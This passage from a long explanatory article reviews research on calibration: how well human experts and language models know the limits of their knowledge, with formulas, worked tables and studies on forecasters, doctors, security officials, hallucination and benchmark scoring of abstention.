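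Another group had a system that was more confident when it was wrong. Participants' accuracy in this group rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of them were still right in at most 60% of the last 20 rounds. A perfect observer could have reached 97% in every group, because the researchers had made the confidence unusually informative. The man with the medicines has a harder task because he may never find out whether an answer was right, so someone with a record has to do the relabelling for him.

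### When discrimination makes up for lower accuracy

In the earlier dot-counting experiment, people did better with the least accurate assistant than with three others that were more accurate but had lower discrimination. Li and Steyvers had used a mathematical model to predict that such reversals could happen, and under what conditions.

A person who is right with probability h on their own consults an AI system that is right with probability a. The person knows what the system's confidence is worth and follows its answer whenever that answer is more likely to be right than their own. The model measures discrimination by d, the distance between the system's average confidence on right and wrong answers, in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. The AUROC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the person's final accuracy is

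h[aΦ(r) + (1 − a)Φ(r + d)] + a[1 − Φ(r)], with r = [logit(h) − logit(a)]/d − d/2.

Here logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x). Φ(r) is the share of the system's right answers that the person overrides, and Φ(r + d) is the share of its wrong answers that they override. The last term covers the right answers they follow, and the rest covers the answers they override, on which they are right with probability h. Greater discrimination helps because it lets the person override more of the wrong answers and fewer of the right ones.

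Putting two of the experiment's assistants into the formula shows how much depends on the person:

| Person's accuracy alone | Final accuracy with an AI system right 66% of the time, AUROC 0.76 | Final accuracy with an AI system right 55% of the time, AUROC 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 58% |
| 30% | 67% | 66% |
| 55% | 71% | 77% |
| 80% | 82% | 89% |

The more accurate system is still better for someone who is close to guessing. The two systems are about equally good for someone who is right 30% of the time, and the less accurate one is better for anyone who is right more often.

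The row for 55% describes the experiment's participants, whose results of 69% and 78% were close to the prediction. After adjusting for whether a participant's first answer was right, the odds of a right final answer with the more accurate assistant were 0.56 times the odds with the less accurate one. Higher discrimination also made participants more likely to beat both their own unaided accuracy and the assistant's. For the best assistant, which was right 66% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.99, the formula predicts 82%, but participants reached 78%. Li and Steyvers describe their model as an upper bound because people don't know exactly how reliable an assistant's confidence is.

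The formula also assumes that the person is equally likely to be right whether the system is right or wrong. A pharmacist and a chatbot that both learned from the same outdated reference book would break this assumption, because a pharmacist who overrode the chatbot's mistake would then make the same one. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) extends the model by adding the correlation between human and AI errors.

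### Too few answers

A source that gets 60 out of 60 questions right may still be wrong 5% of the time, because a source with that error rate has about a 1 in 22 chance of getting 60 in a row right. As a quick rule, after n answers without a mistake, the error rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. That is 5% for 60 answers and 1% for 300. A user with L = 39 needs an answer to be 97.5% likely to be right, and it would take about 120 right answers in a row to establish that.

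A perfect record also gives no evidence about discrimination, because there are no wrong answers to compare with the right ones. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) used a six-question test and had to exclude 64 of the 146 participants in one group from its AUROC analysis because each had answered every question correctly or every question incorrectly.

Rahnev (2025) recommends at least 100 answers per person for comparing individuals on discrimination. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* examined 17 measures of it, including the AUROC, using data from people who made simple two-way choices. Rahnev scored each person's odd-numbered and even-numbered answers separately and checked whether the two scores agreed across people. The average correlation was 0.42 with 50 answers and 0.86 with 100, and going beyond 200 added little. Scores from different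 days agreed much less well. Even with 400 answers, no measure had a reliability above 0.75, so a single session may not be a good guide to how someone will do next month.

Measuring calibration also takes a large sample, because each confidence group needs enough answers of its own. Of the 50 answers Tess marked "90%", 64% were correct, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 50% and 76%. That is almost enough to show that these answers fall below a user's 75% threshold. Small samples also inflate the ECE, because chance gaps in either direction add to it rather than cancelling out. A perfectly calibrated source that gives 20 answers at each of five confidence levels, from 55% to 95%, will have an ECE of about 7 percentage points on average. Tess's 14.5 is well above that, but a hospital need not worry about a source that scores 6 on a test of 100 answers.

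These figures assume the questions are independent. If 20 of the 100 questions depend on the same fact about one enzyme, a source that misremembers the fact gets all 20 wrong, so the test provides much less evidence than 100 independent questions would. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore lists independent outcomes among the main qualities of a good question set.

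Marking errors matter most when testing the best sources. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% when researchers used an automated search to determine the answers to forecasting questions. At that rate, a source that is never wrong could appear wrong on up to five answers in 100.

### Easy questions

Easy questions improve almost every score. A source that is right on 95% of easy questions and says "95%" every time has a Brier score of 0.0475, far better than Sam's 0.1344, although its confidence is as uninformative as Rosa's. Murphy's uncertainty term accounts for the whole difference. Brier scores should therefore be compared only between sources that have answered the same questions or equally difficult ones.

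Even when forecasters answer the same questions, the mix of questions affects who gets the best score. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the 50% events scores 0.125. One who has no special knowledge of the rare events but does moderately well on the 50% events scores about 0.1, which is better because lower scores are better. If the rare events are dangerous drug reactions, a hospital would probably prefer the forecaster with the worse score.

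The AUROC also depends on how hard the questions are, even though it compares a source's right answers only with its own wrong ones. Rahnev found that it rose sharply as tasks became easier, with an average difference of 2.29 standard deviations between the hardest and easiest conditions. Dividing the AUROC by the value expected from a person's performance changed this difference to −0.39, a slight overcorrection. The simplest precaution for the hospital is to test with questions as hard as the ones its patients ask.

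### A change of subject

A source can be well calibrated overall and badly calibrated on every subject. Suppose it always gives 90% confidence and is right on 99 of 100 questions about dosage and 81 of 100 about drug interactions. Its calibration error over all 200 questions is 0, but someone asking whether two medicines interact faces a 19% risk of a wrong answer, nearly twice the 10% that the source's confidence implies. A hospital can discover this only by scoring each subject separately, with enough questions on each.

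Many tests cover a narrow range of subjects. Paleka and colleagues found that 3,353 of the 6,402 questions in ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasting, concerned security and defence. All but 133 of those came from a single database of armed conflicts. A good score on ForecastBench is therefore weak evidence that a system forecasts other subjects well.

According to Rahnev, it is still hotly debated whether discrimination in humans is a general ability that carries over from one subject to another. *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types*, which tested people on visual and memory tasks, found that the link between domains depends on the type of task. Until there is better evidence, it is safer to treat a record on one subject as covering only that subject.

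### Questions chosen by the source

If Sam could choose which questions to answer, he might answer only the 50 he was sure of and get 96% right. Someone who saw only those answers would greatly overestimate how much he knows. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) addresses this problem among amateur forecasters, who could improve their Brier scores by choosing easy questions. The paper compares each forecast's score with other people's scores on the same question by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. ForecastBench similarly subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026).

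A source's choice of questions can also be informative. Sam would have to know which 50 answers to trust, and the hospital is trying to measure that knowledge. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, found that good forecasters tended to choose more questions than bad forecasters did, and that including these choices improved estimates of ability. The hospital should therefore set the questions itself, let the source decline any of them, and record which ones it declines. It can then compare sources at the same share of questions answered. If it also asks for a best guess on each declined question, it can check whether the source was right to decline.

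## How well human experts know the limits of their knowledge

The man with the two medicines cannot give his pharmacist a 100-question test, and she has probably never taken one. He can still learn something from research comparing how confident experts in many other professions were with how often they were right. The results differ enormously. People can take weather forecasters' chances of rain almost at face value, whereas most of the officials in a large survey of security professionals would have scored better by answering "50%" to every question.

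### Weather forecasters

The US National Weather Service has issued probabilities of rain nationwide since 1965. A forecaster who says "30%" today knows by tomorrow whether it rained, and will probably say "30%" again within a week or two. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from working forecasts and experiments that forecasters could give reliable (well-calibrated) probabilities of this kind.

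The two researchers also tested forecasters in four of the service's offices and reported the results in *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (1973). In one task, forecasters gave a range for a temperature and the probability that the true value would fall inside it. Most people make such ranges too narrow. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips reviewed the research up to 1980 in *Calibration of Probabilities* and found that ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time missed it 20% to 50% of the time. Some data suggested that weather forecasters avoided this error, but the reviewers could not tell whether this was because of training, experience, special instructions or because tomorrow's high temperature is easier to estimate than most quantities.

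Meteorologists do less well when they forecast further ahead. US outlooks for the coming months, issued between 1995 and 1998, gave probabilities that differed greatly from the observed frequencies, apparently because those years were warmer and wetter than the reference period. Events given higher probabilities still happened more often, so the outlooks had good discrimination but poor calibration.

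### Doctors

*Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 1981, reprinted 2009) found that doctors treating outpatients with possible pneumonia overestimated the probability of the disease. However, they were sensitive to how strongly the presence or absence of each symptom predicted pneumonia, and they appeared to take correct account of how common it was. Their estimates were therefore still informative about which patients were more likely to have it. Some of the overestimation may have come from caution, since missing a case of pneumonia does far more harm than ordering an unnecessary X-ray.

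Meyer and colleagues (2013) gave 118 physicians four written cases, two easier and two harder. The physicians diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones, yet their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. Meyer and colleagues had expected confidence to fall along with accuracy, according to *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, a later study of skin diagnoses.

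Newer studies have found the same pattern at other career stages and in other health professions. *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (2023) tested doctors in training. *Effect of Intolerance of Uncertainty and Resource Consumption on Therapeutic Strategies* (2025) gave 127 physiotherapists three virtual patients with back pain. On the easy case, 94% of them chose ordinary low back pain. On the difficult one, only 42% chose the most common answer, cancer that had spread to the spine, so at most 42% were right.

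| | Confidence, easy cases | Right, easy cases | Confidence, hard cases | Right, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians (Meyer and colleagues) | 7.2 out of 10 | 55% | 6.4 out of 10 | 6% |
| Medical interns | 6.3 out of 10 | 65% | 5.4 out of 10 | 40% |
| Physiotherapists | 76 out of 100 | 94% | 63 out of 100 | at most 42% |

These figures show that confidence changed much less than accuracy. They are an uncertain guide to calibration, because someone who rates their confidence at 6.4 out of 10 may not mean that they expect to be right 64% of the time.

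### The hard-easy effect

Lichtenstein and colleagues had already found that people are more overconfident on harder tasks, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. On very easy questions people can be underconfident, as the physiotherapists seem to have been. The effect arises whenever people's confidence changes too little with difficulty. A doctor who felt 70% sure of every diagnosis would be underconfident about the common complaints she gets right 95% of the time, and badly overconfident about the rare ones she gets right 20% of the time.

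Part of the effect may come from how researchers choose cases. If they call a case hard because many doctors got it wrong, they will tend to pick cases with misleading symptoms, and misled doctors feel sure of their diagnoses. But real patients also have misleading symptoms, and they often see a specialist because their case has already puzzled someone else.

*Effects of deliberate reflection* suggests that doctors need the same knowledge to judge how far to trust a diagnosis as they do to make it. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* (2025), for example, average confidence stayed between 6.1 and 7.2 out of 10 across seven cases, while the share of correct answers ranged from 35% to 70%. Participants were, on average, slightly more confident about the case that only 35% got right than about a case that 54% got right.

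Doctors may notice that a case is difficult without becoming less confident. In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience* (2025), a European study of possible melanomas on the face, participants' accuracy did not appear to be related to their confidence, but it was roughly related to how hard they rated each case. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* reports that hospital residents found the cases they got right less complex than the ones they got wrong, but wanted to look something up nearly as often when they were right (59% of the time) as when they were wrong (68%), a difference that could be due to chance. A patient might therefore learn more by asking "Is this a difficult case?" than "Are you sure?", although neither study tested this.

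Among the same residents, differences in average confidence accounted for only 3% of the differences in average accuracy, which is a reason not to choose the doctor who sounds surest.

### Politics, intelligence and research

Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political experts and published the results in 2005. The experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers did (Kahneman and Klein, 2009, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*). *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* reports that Tetlock's "foxes", who drew on many sources and points of view, tended to do better than his "hedgehogs", who kept to one field.

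Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-term political forecasting is impossible because history is too complex. Some political questions can still be forecast. The Good Judgment Project recruited more than 2,000 people to forecast world events and identified a group of "superforecasters" whose predictions were highly accurate. Its participants as a whole were moderately overconfident, and the events they called 95% likely happened about 85% of the time.

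Security officials did much worse in Friedman (2025), *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*. Friedman surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 countries at four defence colleges. Each estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When they said 90%, the statement was true only 57% of the time, and when they said 10%, it was true 32% of the time. When they said 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, acting on their 90% judgements would do more harm than good on average.

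The officials' average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.280. Answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.250, and 68% of the officials did worse than that. They had some knowledge, since the statements they thought likelier were more often true, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit to their scores. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better if they had made every judgement less certain.

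The officials were also too ready to believe whatever a question proposed. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100%. Across 280 such pairs of questions, the average total was 110%, and 244 pairs totalled more than 100%. A client can guard against this by asking an expert for both the chance that a plan will fail and the chance that it will work.

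By contrast, Friedman cites a study in which David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by the Middle East division of Canada's Intelligence Secretariat and found them systematically underconfident. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Mandel and Barnes scored forecasts that analysts had made in their work, on a region they covered, whereas Friedman's officials gave quick survey answers on many subjects. Mandel and Barnes's data also come from one office. Two smaller studies of US intelligence gave mixed results. One found overconfidence about nuclear proliferation that diminished over the years, and the other found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others. On this evidence, a client should give more weight to an expert's considered written opinion than to a quick answer, but should not assume that every profession errs in the same direction.

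Scientists can be overconfident even about their own projects. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* compared the forecasts of researchers who led trials with what happened. On average, the researchers gave their trials a 72% chance of closing on time, but only 13% did. They gave them a 79% chance of recruiting enough patients, and 43% did. Their forecasts were closer for whether a trial would achieve its main scientific result, at 60% against an actual 43%, and they were moderately good at telling which trials would succeed.

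More specialised knowledge doesn't necessarily improve experts' forecasts. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, experts forecast whether repeats of five laboratory studies would confirm the original findings, and none did. Forecasts of whether the repeats would reach statistical significance had an average Brier score of 0.55, where lower is better and always answering 50% would score 0.25. Researchers with specific expertise scored 0.61 and the others 0.52. Because there were only five studies, all with the same outcome, these scores don't prove that specialists are worse forecasters, but they give no sign that specialists are better.

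### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had spent his studying firefighters and others whose intuition works. But they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The situation must contain clues that predict the outcome, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those clues.

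A burning building often gives signs that it is about to collapse, and an experienced fire commander has seen many fires. Nurses in newborn intensive care units could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. A trader may have as much experience as these nurses and feel just as sure about a share, but if public information could predict the share's price, the price would already reflect that information.

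Quick feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his suspicions by feeling patients' tongues, and he infected them because he didn't wash his hands in between. Each correct prediction would have made him more confident in his intuition.

Having a lot of information does not guarantee good judgement either. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (2026) describes a study in which the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave clinicians information about one patient in stages. Their confidence rose substantially with each stage, but their accuracy improved only modestly. Kahneman and Klein suggest that people feel sure when their information forms a consistent story, even if that information is flimsy or repetitive.

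The best and worst records fit the two conditions fairly well. Rain is partly predictable, and a forecaster sees hundreds of similar cases a year, gives a probability for each and finds out the next day whether it rained. Friedman observes that most security organisations do not systematically collect the data they would need to find and correct their staff's errors. A trial leader may run only a few trials in a career and wait years for each result. Because weather forecasters have all these advantages, we cannot tell from their success which one matters most.

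Scoring probably matters because vague opinions make it easy for people to overlook their mistakes. A forecaster who has given forty events a 70% chance can count how many of them happened. The phrase "there is a real risk" cannot be checked this way, so an adviser who uses it can remember being right whatever happened. Friedman cites Tetlock's finding that experts take credit for their successes and explain away their failures.

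The case for rewarding accuracy over confidence is weaker. The experts Klein studied seemed less prone to overconfidence, perhaps partly because they faced personal risks if they were wrong. Engineers and weather forecasters typically resisted requests to judge matters outside their competence. But security officials also have strong reasons to be accurate, and an older review by Baruch Fischhoff found that rewards, warnings and clear instructions did little to reduce overconfidence. Rewards may help only when people can see their errors. They can also discourage accuracy, since a trial leader who forecasts a two-year delay may find it harder to get funding.

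The two conditions apply to tasks more than to professions. In a 1992 review of research on expertise, James Shanteau listed livestock judges, astronomers and test pilots among those who performed well, and stockbrokers, court judges and psychiatrists among those who did not. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill within a profession fractionated expertise and believe it is the norm. An auditor may be excellent at checking unpaid bills and poor at spotting fraud, and a financial analyst who can judge whether a company will do well may have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Like Socrates' craftsmen, such people have good grounds for confidence in one task and carry that confidence over to another. Both they and their clients find it hard to tell where their skill ends.

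Kahneman and Klein differ in emphasis. Klein stresses that real experts often notice when a situation is abnormal and slow down to investigate, as a good doctor does when a patient's symptoms fit no familiar disease. Kahneman stresses that experts have no comparable sense of whether an intuition came from skill or from a guess. Both can be true, since noticing that a case looks odd is different from noticing a mistake in one's own reasoning. The first ability doesn't help patients whose cases look ordinary.

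### Three kinds of overconfidence

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Don Moore and Paul Healy distinguish three errors that are all called overconfidence. A pharmacist overestimates her score if she thinks she got 90 test questions right but got 80. She ranks herself too high if she thinks she did better than 90% of her colleagues but did better than only half. And if she gives ranges for drug doses that she is 90% sure of, her ranges are too narrow if only half of them contain the correct dose.

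The first two errors often go in opposite directions. Suppose people expect to score about 70 on a quiz, but it turns out to be hard and the average score is 40. They notice that it went badly and guess 50 for themselves. They know less about how others did, so they stay closer to their first expectation and guess 60 for them. They have overestimated their own score but ranked themselves below average. On an easy quiz with an average score of 95, they might guess 88 for themselves and 80 for everyone else, so they underestimate their score and rank themselves too high.

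A specialist who admits that colleagues know more than she does may still be too sure of her own answer. Her patient needs to know how likely that answer is to be right, and her admission only describes how she compares with her colleagues.

### Are the unskilled unaware of it?

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued that people who lack a skill also lack what they would need to notice its absence, a claim now known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. Someone who cannot tell a valid argument from an invalid one will make bad arguments and judge them to be good. Kruger and Dunning gave students tests of humour, logic and grammar. On average, those in the bottom quarter did better than only 12% of the group but thought they had done better than 62%. The best students ranked themselves somewhat too low.

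Critics replied that two ordinary facts could produce this pattern. Most people think they are better than average at familiar tasks, and they have only a rough idea of where they stand. When guesses follow true rank only loosely, people at the bottom have little room to guess too low, and people at the top have little room to guess too high. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Luck on the test adds to the effect, because some people in the bottom quarter had a bad day and are better than their scores.

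A made-up group shows how much this can explain. Suppose everyone estimates their percentile by the same formula,

estimate = s + 0.2 × (true percentile − 50),

where s is 65 on an easy test, because people feel above average, and 35 on a hard one.

| | True percentile | Estimate on an easy test | Estimate on a hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | 12.5 | 57.5 | 27.5 |
| Top quarter | 87.5 | 72.5 | 42.5 |

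On the easy test, the bottom quarter overrate themselves by 45 points and the top quarter underrate themselves by 15, much as Kruger and Dunning found. Yet everyone in this group has equal insight. On the hard test the errors are reversed, and the best performers seem unaware. Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006) found such a reversal in real people. On difficult tasks, the best performers judged their rank less accurately than the worst did. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) compared the measured intelligence of 929 people with their own estimates of it, using methods that regression to the mean does not distort, and found little sign that people with low scores especially lacked insight.

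Part of the original claim holds up. Poor performers do overrate themselves on many ordinary tasks, and the cause matters little to someone choosing an adviser. Kruger and Dunning also gave some students a short lesson in logic, after which the weak ones judged their earlier answers more realistically, which regression to the mean does not easily explain. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) compared mathematical models of self-assessment and concluded that low performers were worse at telling whether their individual answers were right. The effect is a difference in degree, though, and the critics' statistical explanation accounts for much of the famous graph.

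Skill does not solve the problem either. In *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, Han and Dunning (2024) quizzed experts and non-experts on climate science, psychological statistics and investment, and compared their confidence in right and wrong answers. Barksdale reports in *The Overconfidence Game* that they concluded experts were surer of what they knew, but that expertise hid from them what they did not know. So a client who finds a real expert is more likely to get a right answer, but should not expect the expert to warn them when an answer is wrong.

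### Can experts learn to be better calibrated?

A brief warning about overconfidence can improve experts' estimates immediately. Before Friedman's survey, randomly chosen officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been far too certain. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the other officials. Greater caution accounted for 91% of the improvement, so they had mainly learned to use less extreme numbers. Their score was still worse than the 0.250 they would have had by answering "50%" every time, and Friedman measured it only minutes after the warning. The same advice might also worsen the estimates of a group that is already too cautious, such as the Canadian analysts.

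Longer training has had some success. Friedman reports that a one-hour online course improved forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, and that six instructional videos improved intelligence analysts' accuracy. But much professional training has little evidence behind it. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue that intelligence agencies adopted their methods on the authority of respected insiders without testing them properly, and that some of these methods may make analysis worse.

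The gains from calibration training transfer only to a limited extent. In *Training for calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained people to give better probabilities and then tested them on other tasks. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with only three sessions gave the same result, and about a third of the participants had used probabilities quite well on some tasks before any training. In a passage quoted in Library of Professional Coaching's *Expertise And Ignorance*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein write that professionals who have learned to avoid biases in their own area often struggle to do so elsewhere.

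Feedback may also fail on difficult cases, where people need it most. The study of medical interns compared three groups: one received no feedback, one learned how well it had done, and one received information about the cases. On easy cases, differences in confidence accounted for 6% of the differences in accuracy among interns without feedback, 11% among those with feedback on performance and 22% among those given information. On difficult cases, the figure was 1% or 2% in every group. These percentages measure whether the more confident interns were also more accurate, not whether each intern could pick out her own mistakes. Still, a course on overconfidence gives a client little reason to trust an expert's "90%" on a hard case.

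### What to ask about an expert's field

The man at the pharmacy counter can use some of this without understanding pharmacology. He can ask about the conditions in which his pharmacist learned it.

- **Can anyone predict this?** Whether two medicines interact is usually a question with a known answer. Whether he will be the one patient in 200 who bleeds may be beyond everybody, and an expert who sounds certain about it deserves suspicion.
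- **How many cases like mine have you dealt with?** Thirty years behind the counter is not thirty years of this combination, in someone with his kidneys.
- **How do you find out when you are wrong, and how soon?** A customer who falls ill may go to a hospital and never return to the pharmacy, so she may take silence for success. A hospital pharmacist who follows patients' blood tests has a better chance of noticing.
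- **Has anyone kept score?** Audits or recorded forecasts are worth more than a general reputation. If she has given numbers, he can ask how often her "90%" was right.
- **What happens to you if you are wrong, and what happens if you say you don't know?** An adviser who loses clients by admitting doubt has a reason to sound surer than she is.
- **Is this part of your normal work, or next door to it?** If it is next door, she may know a colleague who does it every day.

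## How well language models know the limits of their knowledge

The man can ask his pharmacist how she learned her job and how she finds out about her mistakes. To answer those questions about a chatbot, researchers have to look at how developers train it and score its answers. In pretraining, the first stage, a language model learns to predict the next word of existing text. Developers then train it further and compare versions of it on standard tests. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining leads a model to make up certain facts, and that the tests then reward it for guessing. Three of the four authors did the work at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. They know the industry from the inside, but OpenAI benefits from an explanation that puts part of the blame on tests every developer uses.

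### Facts that appear only once

A language model can't work out a person's birthday from their name, so it has to memorise each one. Einstein's birthday appears in many texts, but a shopkeeper's may appear only in an obituary. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of further mentions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen, by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. A model that imitates its training text will usually give a date for these people anyway, because texts that mention a birthday usually give one, and its guess will be wrong 364 times in 365.

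Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this for facts that follow no pattern:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the training text, and pretraining tends to make it small. With s at 20%, 100 million examples and δ at 0, the error rate is at least 18%. The result holds with at least 99% probability, even if the training text has no false statements and includes plenty of examples of people saying "I don't know".

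The more general proof starts from the idea that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. A text generator can serve as a test of truth if we accept every statement to which it gives a probability above some cut-off. Apart from small corrections, the generator's error rate is at least twice that of the test. If a shopkeeper's birthday never appeared in training, no test can distinguish the real date from an invented one, so the generator must make mistakes there.

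A user has reason to distrust details that few texts repeat, such as the birthday of someone who isn't famous or a decision recorded in the minutes of a town meeting. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because so many texts name it. But rarity doesn't explain why models often invent references to books and articles, since real ones usually appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Models also miscount the letters in a word, because they process text in fragments that are often longer than a letter.

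By the same reasoning, the man can expect a better answer about two common medicines whose interaction is covered in many textbooks than about a pair that appears in a single case report. The formula doesn't strictly apply to him, because pharmacology has patterns, and a model that has never read about his second medicine may still get the answer right from what it learned about similar drugs.

### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

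The formula describes a model straight after pretraining. Later training can teach it to decline questions about names it doesn't recognise, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In effect L is 0, so any guess is worth making. Kalai and colleagues found that only one of ten influential tests gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. That test, WildBench, marks replies out of 10, and under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower (3 or 4) than a fair reply with factual errors (5 or 6).

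Of the two OpenAI models compared earlier, o4-mini guessed more and had the higher accuracy. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini stopped declining questions and overtook o4-mini, with 21.8% right against 20.2%. It answered about 62 more questions in every 100 but got only about 6 of those right, or 9%, compared with 43% of the questions it had chosen to answer when it could decline. So it had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

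Developers may not train and choose models for accuracy alone. GPT-5-mini declines to answer many questions, which suggests that at least one developer has also rewarded restraint.

Some rankings have started to reward models for not giving a wrong answer when they don't know the right one. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests in its main index. Raschka reports in *aa intelligence index* that version 5.0 gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on a test of factual knowledge and 5% to how well a model avoids wrong answers when it lacks the right one. Under these weights, a model that gets half of the questions right, gets a quarter wrong and declines the rest would raise its score by guessing once more only if the guess is at least 67% likely to be right.

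### Asking the same question twice

Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple remedy on four leading models of 2025. Each model answered every question in SimpleQA, the same set of 4,326 short factual questions, twice, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the researchers kept the first answer. Otherwise, they counted the model as abstaining. Each cell in this table gives the figure for single answers first, then the figure with the check. The figures for wrong answers were calculated by subtraction from the published scores.

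| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% | 72% → 87% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% | 53% → 75% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% | 51% → 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% | 55% → 63% |

With the check, GPT-5 gave 7 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. Most users would welcome that change, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the check had made all four models worse.

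A chatbot user can do something similar by asking the question again in a new chat. Different answers are a good reason to look further, but matching answers are weaker evidence, because a model can make the same mistake twice. A quarter of GPT-5's answers that passed the check were wrong, so a user with L = 3 would on average gain nothing by acting on them and would lose by acting on Claude Opus 4.5's. SimpleQA is a hard test, and the researchers used each model's default settings, so the table is a poor guide to which model is best.

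### Stating the penalty in the question

The paper's main proposal is the "open rubric", a test question that states how the marker will score right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. In one version, abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer, so a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. This has the same effect as a penalty of L = 3. A model that can adjust to the rubric should guess freely in an exam and hold back when errors are harmful.

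Stating the scoring rule helped even without a second answer. With a penalty of 1, including the rule in the question raised GPT-5's average score per question from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. All four models also abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they all still scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that fewer than 90% of the model's answers were right, although it had been told to answer only when it was more than 90% sure. A reply to the prompt "answer only if you are 90% sure" may therefore be less than 90% reliable. Checking for agreement improved the scores at every penalty, even at 0, where the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

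Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers. Tests with an open rubric state this threshold and measure whether the model can follow it. Tests without a stated threshold are closer to ordinary use and measure how the model behaves when it has to guess what the user needs.

### What a model can detect about its own answers

A model that says too much may still have useful information about its own reliability. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced two ways to look for it. For P(True), researchers show a model its own proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability the model gives to "true". For P(IK), short for "I know", they estimate whether the model will get a question right before it answers. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*,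 notes that Kadavath and colleagues trained an extra part of the model to produce P(IK). Kadavath's team also found that models trained on human preferences looked badly calibrated until the team adjusted a single number, the temperature.

Temperature scaling corrects a model's calibration by making its probabilities less extreme without changing their order, much as the hospital corrected Tess's numbers. In one study, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, needed a temperature of 4.1. At that temperature, if the model gave one answer 99% and the only alternative 1%, rescaling would reduce the 99% to about 75%.

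Moon tracked the effect of preference training in four families of small open models whose developers publish versions from each training stage. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by an average of 9 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. After the confidence scores were rescaled, preference training also made little difference to calibration error or AUROC. In these models, preference training inflated the confidence scores but preserved most of their information about which answers were correct.

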